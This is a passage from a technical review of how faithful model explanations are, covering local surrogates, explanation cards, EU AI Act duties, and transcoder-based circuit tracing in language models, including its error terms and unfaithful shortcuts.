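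A certified worst-case error for a linear surrogate likewise rules out every model that differs from the surrogate by more than that error anywhere in the region. Unlike a curvature bound, it can hold across a kink. Either certificate helps only if the reader can trust or check it and the region is large enough to matter. The definition doesn't guarantee a large enough region, since it allows any region with a non-zero share of the data, even a billionth.

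These results conflict with the title of the 2025 paper. Locally stable gradients, nearest counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions can all be informative about very complex functions. The theorems also compare classes of models rather than individual models. The credit model is as simple as a curved function can be, but its gradient is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable. The paper shows that a reader must either know the model's class or have an explanation that covers a region.

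To put this into practice, the 2026 paper proposes explanation cards, which state in plain language where an explanation holds. In one example, an applicant with no savings is refused a loan by a decision tree and advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice remains valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that changes in their job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

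Another card, for a model that predicts heart disease, includes a warning for when a chart of SHAP values is misleading. Such a chart can rise with age even though raising a particular patient's age lowers the prediction, because the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may change too. The card therefore plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies for patients like this one. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own input, a sum of one-input curves approximates the model in that region. If each of d inputs leaves at most ε of the variance in its own SHAP value unexplained, the mean squared error is at most d²ε. With 20 inputs, ε would have to be 0.000025 to guarantee a root mean squared error of at most 0.1.

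### Legal, safety and debugging uses

The EU's AI Act gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy this right. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already argued that such explanations cannot achieve the law's transparency aims when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The newer theorems apply even if the provider is honest and computes every explanation exactly.

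However, a theorem cannot determine what a law requires. A lender might meet a duty to give the reasons for one decision without enabling the applicant to predict any others. The argument is stronger where lawmakers expect people to rely on an explanation when they use a system. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations using those systems the information needed to interpret the output. This duty applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers meet this duty.

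The results mean that, for safety purposes, a gradient alone is not enough to infer that a model will behave acceptably on untested inputs. That inference also requires a curvature bound, a certified region or further tests. The theorems cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work.

Linear explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data, as Günther and colleagues stress. A developer can run the model again, so an explanation only has to suggest what to test. When LIME gave weight to "Posting" and "Host" in a post about religion, a developer could delete those words and see whether the prediction changed. If it did not, the developer would have spent a few minutes on a false lead.

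## What happens when parts of a language model are replaced by piecewise linear ones?

The surrogates discussed so far imitate a whole model, from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network calculates its answers, also build surrogates for its internal layers. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

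### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imitated each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For an input x, the transcoder calculates

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A row of W_enc determines which inputs activate the feature, and the matching column of W_dec is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

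‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (the sum of the activations)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation less accurate.

A transcoder is a ReLU network, so it is a piecewise linear approximation of the MLP. It can have an extremely large number of pieces, but a reader studies the features one at a time.

One feature's direct effect on a feature in a later layer, excluding effects that pass through attention or other features, is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the first feature's column of W_dec with the later feature's row of W_enc. The weights also show which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the small language model GPT-2, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish surnames.

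### Why the error is measured and not bounded

Training reduces the transcoder's average squared error on sampled text. Dunefsky and colleagues measure fidelity by replacing the MLP with the transcoder and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token across a dataset. If the text wasn't used in training, this measurement estimates the average effect on similar text, but it doesn't bound the effect on a particular sentence.

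A worst-case bound on the error would have to be restricted to a region of inputs. In many current models, each MLP neuron multiplies two functions of the input, so as the input moves along a straight line, the MLP's output can grow with the square of the distance. A function with finitely many linear pieces can grow at most in proportion to the distance, so the error has no upper limit over all possible inputs.

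Some transcoders also use JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a threshold and its input above it. When a feature crosses its threshold, the transcoder's output jumps but the MLP's does not, so the worst-case error is again at least half the jump.

Even a proved limit of ε on each layer's error might say little about the final output. If each layer can magnify a difference in its input by up to L, the error after n layers can reach

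ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

For 18 layers, that is 18ε if L is 1 and 262,143ε if L is 2. The limit would also have to hold for the inputs that the altered model produces, which differ from those in the transcoders' training data. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, notes that small errors can build up over 16 layers and four rounds of processing. For 512 prompts, it therefore also compares the original model's images with those produced when all 32 MLPs are replaced.

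### Anthropic's replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in two of Anthropic's models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers trained the features for all layers together, using up to 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. The largest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7% respectively, with averages of 88 and 235 features active per token.

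The replacement model keeps the original attention steps and uses a transcoder's output in place of each MLP's. The research model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50%.

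Agreement can be much higher in other settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though this was measured on prompts from the tasks under study. The two figures come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so the difference between them is not evidence that transcoders improved between 2025 and 2026.

### How error terms produce an exact match

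Because the replacement model often disagrees with the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. At each layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.
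3. They fix the attention patterns at their recorded values. They do the same with the factors that the model uses to rescale its internal values.

The local replacement model then has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

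The exact match is not evidence of faithfulness, because error terms would produce it for any transcoder. If a transcoder always returned zero, each error term would be the MLP's whole output. An error term can also make a bad surrogate match the credit model. The surrogate 7x₂, which ignores income and adds points for debt, gives 14 points to the applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $2,000. Adding an error term of 44 gives 58, the model's score. But if the debt were $10,000 and the error term stayed at 44, the corrected surrogate would return 114, while the model would return 34.

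*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise explains that the error terms account for whatever the transcoders miss. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match with the original model holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

The replacement score used by Ameisen and colleagues is more informative. It measures how much of the output traces back to the prompt through features rather than starting at error terms. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

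Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model determines where to attend. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the question. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model attended.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. A tangent, the simplest useful Taylor approximation, also matches the function's slope at that point. The replacement model's error terms are constants, so they correct its output but not its slope. If the slope is wrong by s, the error at a small distance r is about sr, whereas a tangent's error is of order r².

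### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and observing the effect. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit the same, which supports the idea of separate paths.

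Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed, because measuring the direct effect of one feature on the next with the attention patterns fixed nearly repeats the calculation that produced the graph. Checking whether the change affects later features and the output as predicted is a stronger test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push activations well below zero to change the output.

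Their broader tests gave mixed results. They switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original and local replacement models and compared the results one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the internal values moved in the same direction in both models. At 0.8, even the best rescaling of the replacement's change would leave about 36% of the squared change in the original unexplained. The mismatch grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The graphs are therefore better evidence about effects a few layers away than about long chains.

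### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network calculates the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the same two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced the whole output, although the original network has no special computation for it.

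The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut, because one active feature can replace three. In a simplified version, one feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and the ordinary feature for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar changes for x₂ and x₃. The transcoder is still correct when all three inputs are 1, and when only one is 1 and the others are 0. But if the first two are 1 and the third is 0, it returns 0 for all three outputs instead of 1, 1 and 0. If such inputs are rare, the average error can still be small.

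Olah removed the extra feature by also penalising differences between the transcoder's slopes and the original layer's. The features for the first three inputs still differed slightly from the original's. Olah describes the work as preliminary and low-confidence, and doubts that matching the slopes perfectly is desirable in real models, where each neuron may help represent several concepts.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small model whose first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and whose second layer combines the two results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs using only features that read the original inputs, so its graph showed the model's two steps as one.

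The training penalty in *Circuit Tracing* can favor such shortcuts. It depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated, and concatenating two vectors of equal length gives one only about 1.4 times as long as either. Letting an active feature write to a second layer can therefore add less to the penalty than activating another feature there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

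### How closely do transcoders follow real layers?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 public transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between a transcoder's slopes and those of the MLP it approximates was only about 0.3. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's slopes would leave about 91% of the squared size of the MLP's slopes unexplained. Some mismatch may be harmless, for the reason Olah gives, but the result shows that the training objective does little to make the slopes match.

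Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each that differed only in their random starting weights, and only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. As with the duplicated incomes, the training data did not determine which features the surrogate used.

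They also tried keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction. This matched the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, despite a much larger error in reconstructing the MLP's output. So a lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably mean that the whole model's predictions will match better. But transcoders were much better at detecting rare concepts. For about 76% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, compared with almost none for single neurons.

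### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match nested brackets. They then simplified the attention step, for example by comparing tokens using four numbers instead of 32. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

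Another simplification made each token attend only to the highest-scoring token. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, this simplified model, by contrast, did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. So someone studying a simplified model could either underestimate or overestimate the original's accuracy. Larger models trained on Java code showed similar gaps when tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

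Transcoders differ from these simplifications, but they also learn from a sample of data. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that training on varied text and requiring a match at every layer reduce this risk.

### What researchers have proved

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) proves an error bound for a simpler replacement, deleting small weights from a matrix. The matrix's output changes by at most the norm of the deleted part times the length of the input. This bound covers only the matrix multiplications. The paper measures how errors combine through the nonlinear steps but doesn't prove a bound for them.

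In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved stronger guarantees for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is fixed at constant values. They joined each circuit to the full network so that both received the same input, then used α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stayed close for every input in a small region. The table compares these circuits with ones checked only on sampled inputs. All the certified circuits passed the robustness test, as the method guarantees.

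| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average time, sampled | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so the main cost of the guarantee was time. But the networks were all small image models.

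The same method could in principle compare an MLP with its transcoder, since both take the same input. However, a transcoder with 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. A certificate for one layer also would not show how that transcoder's errors combine with those of transcoders in other layers.
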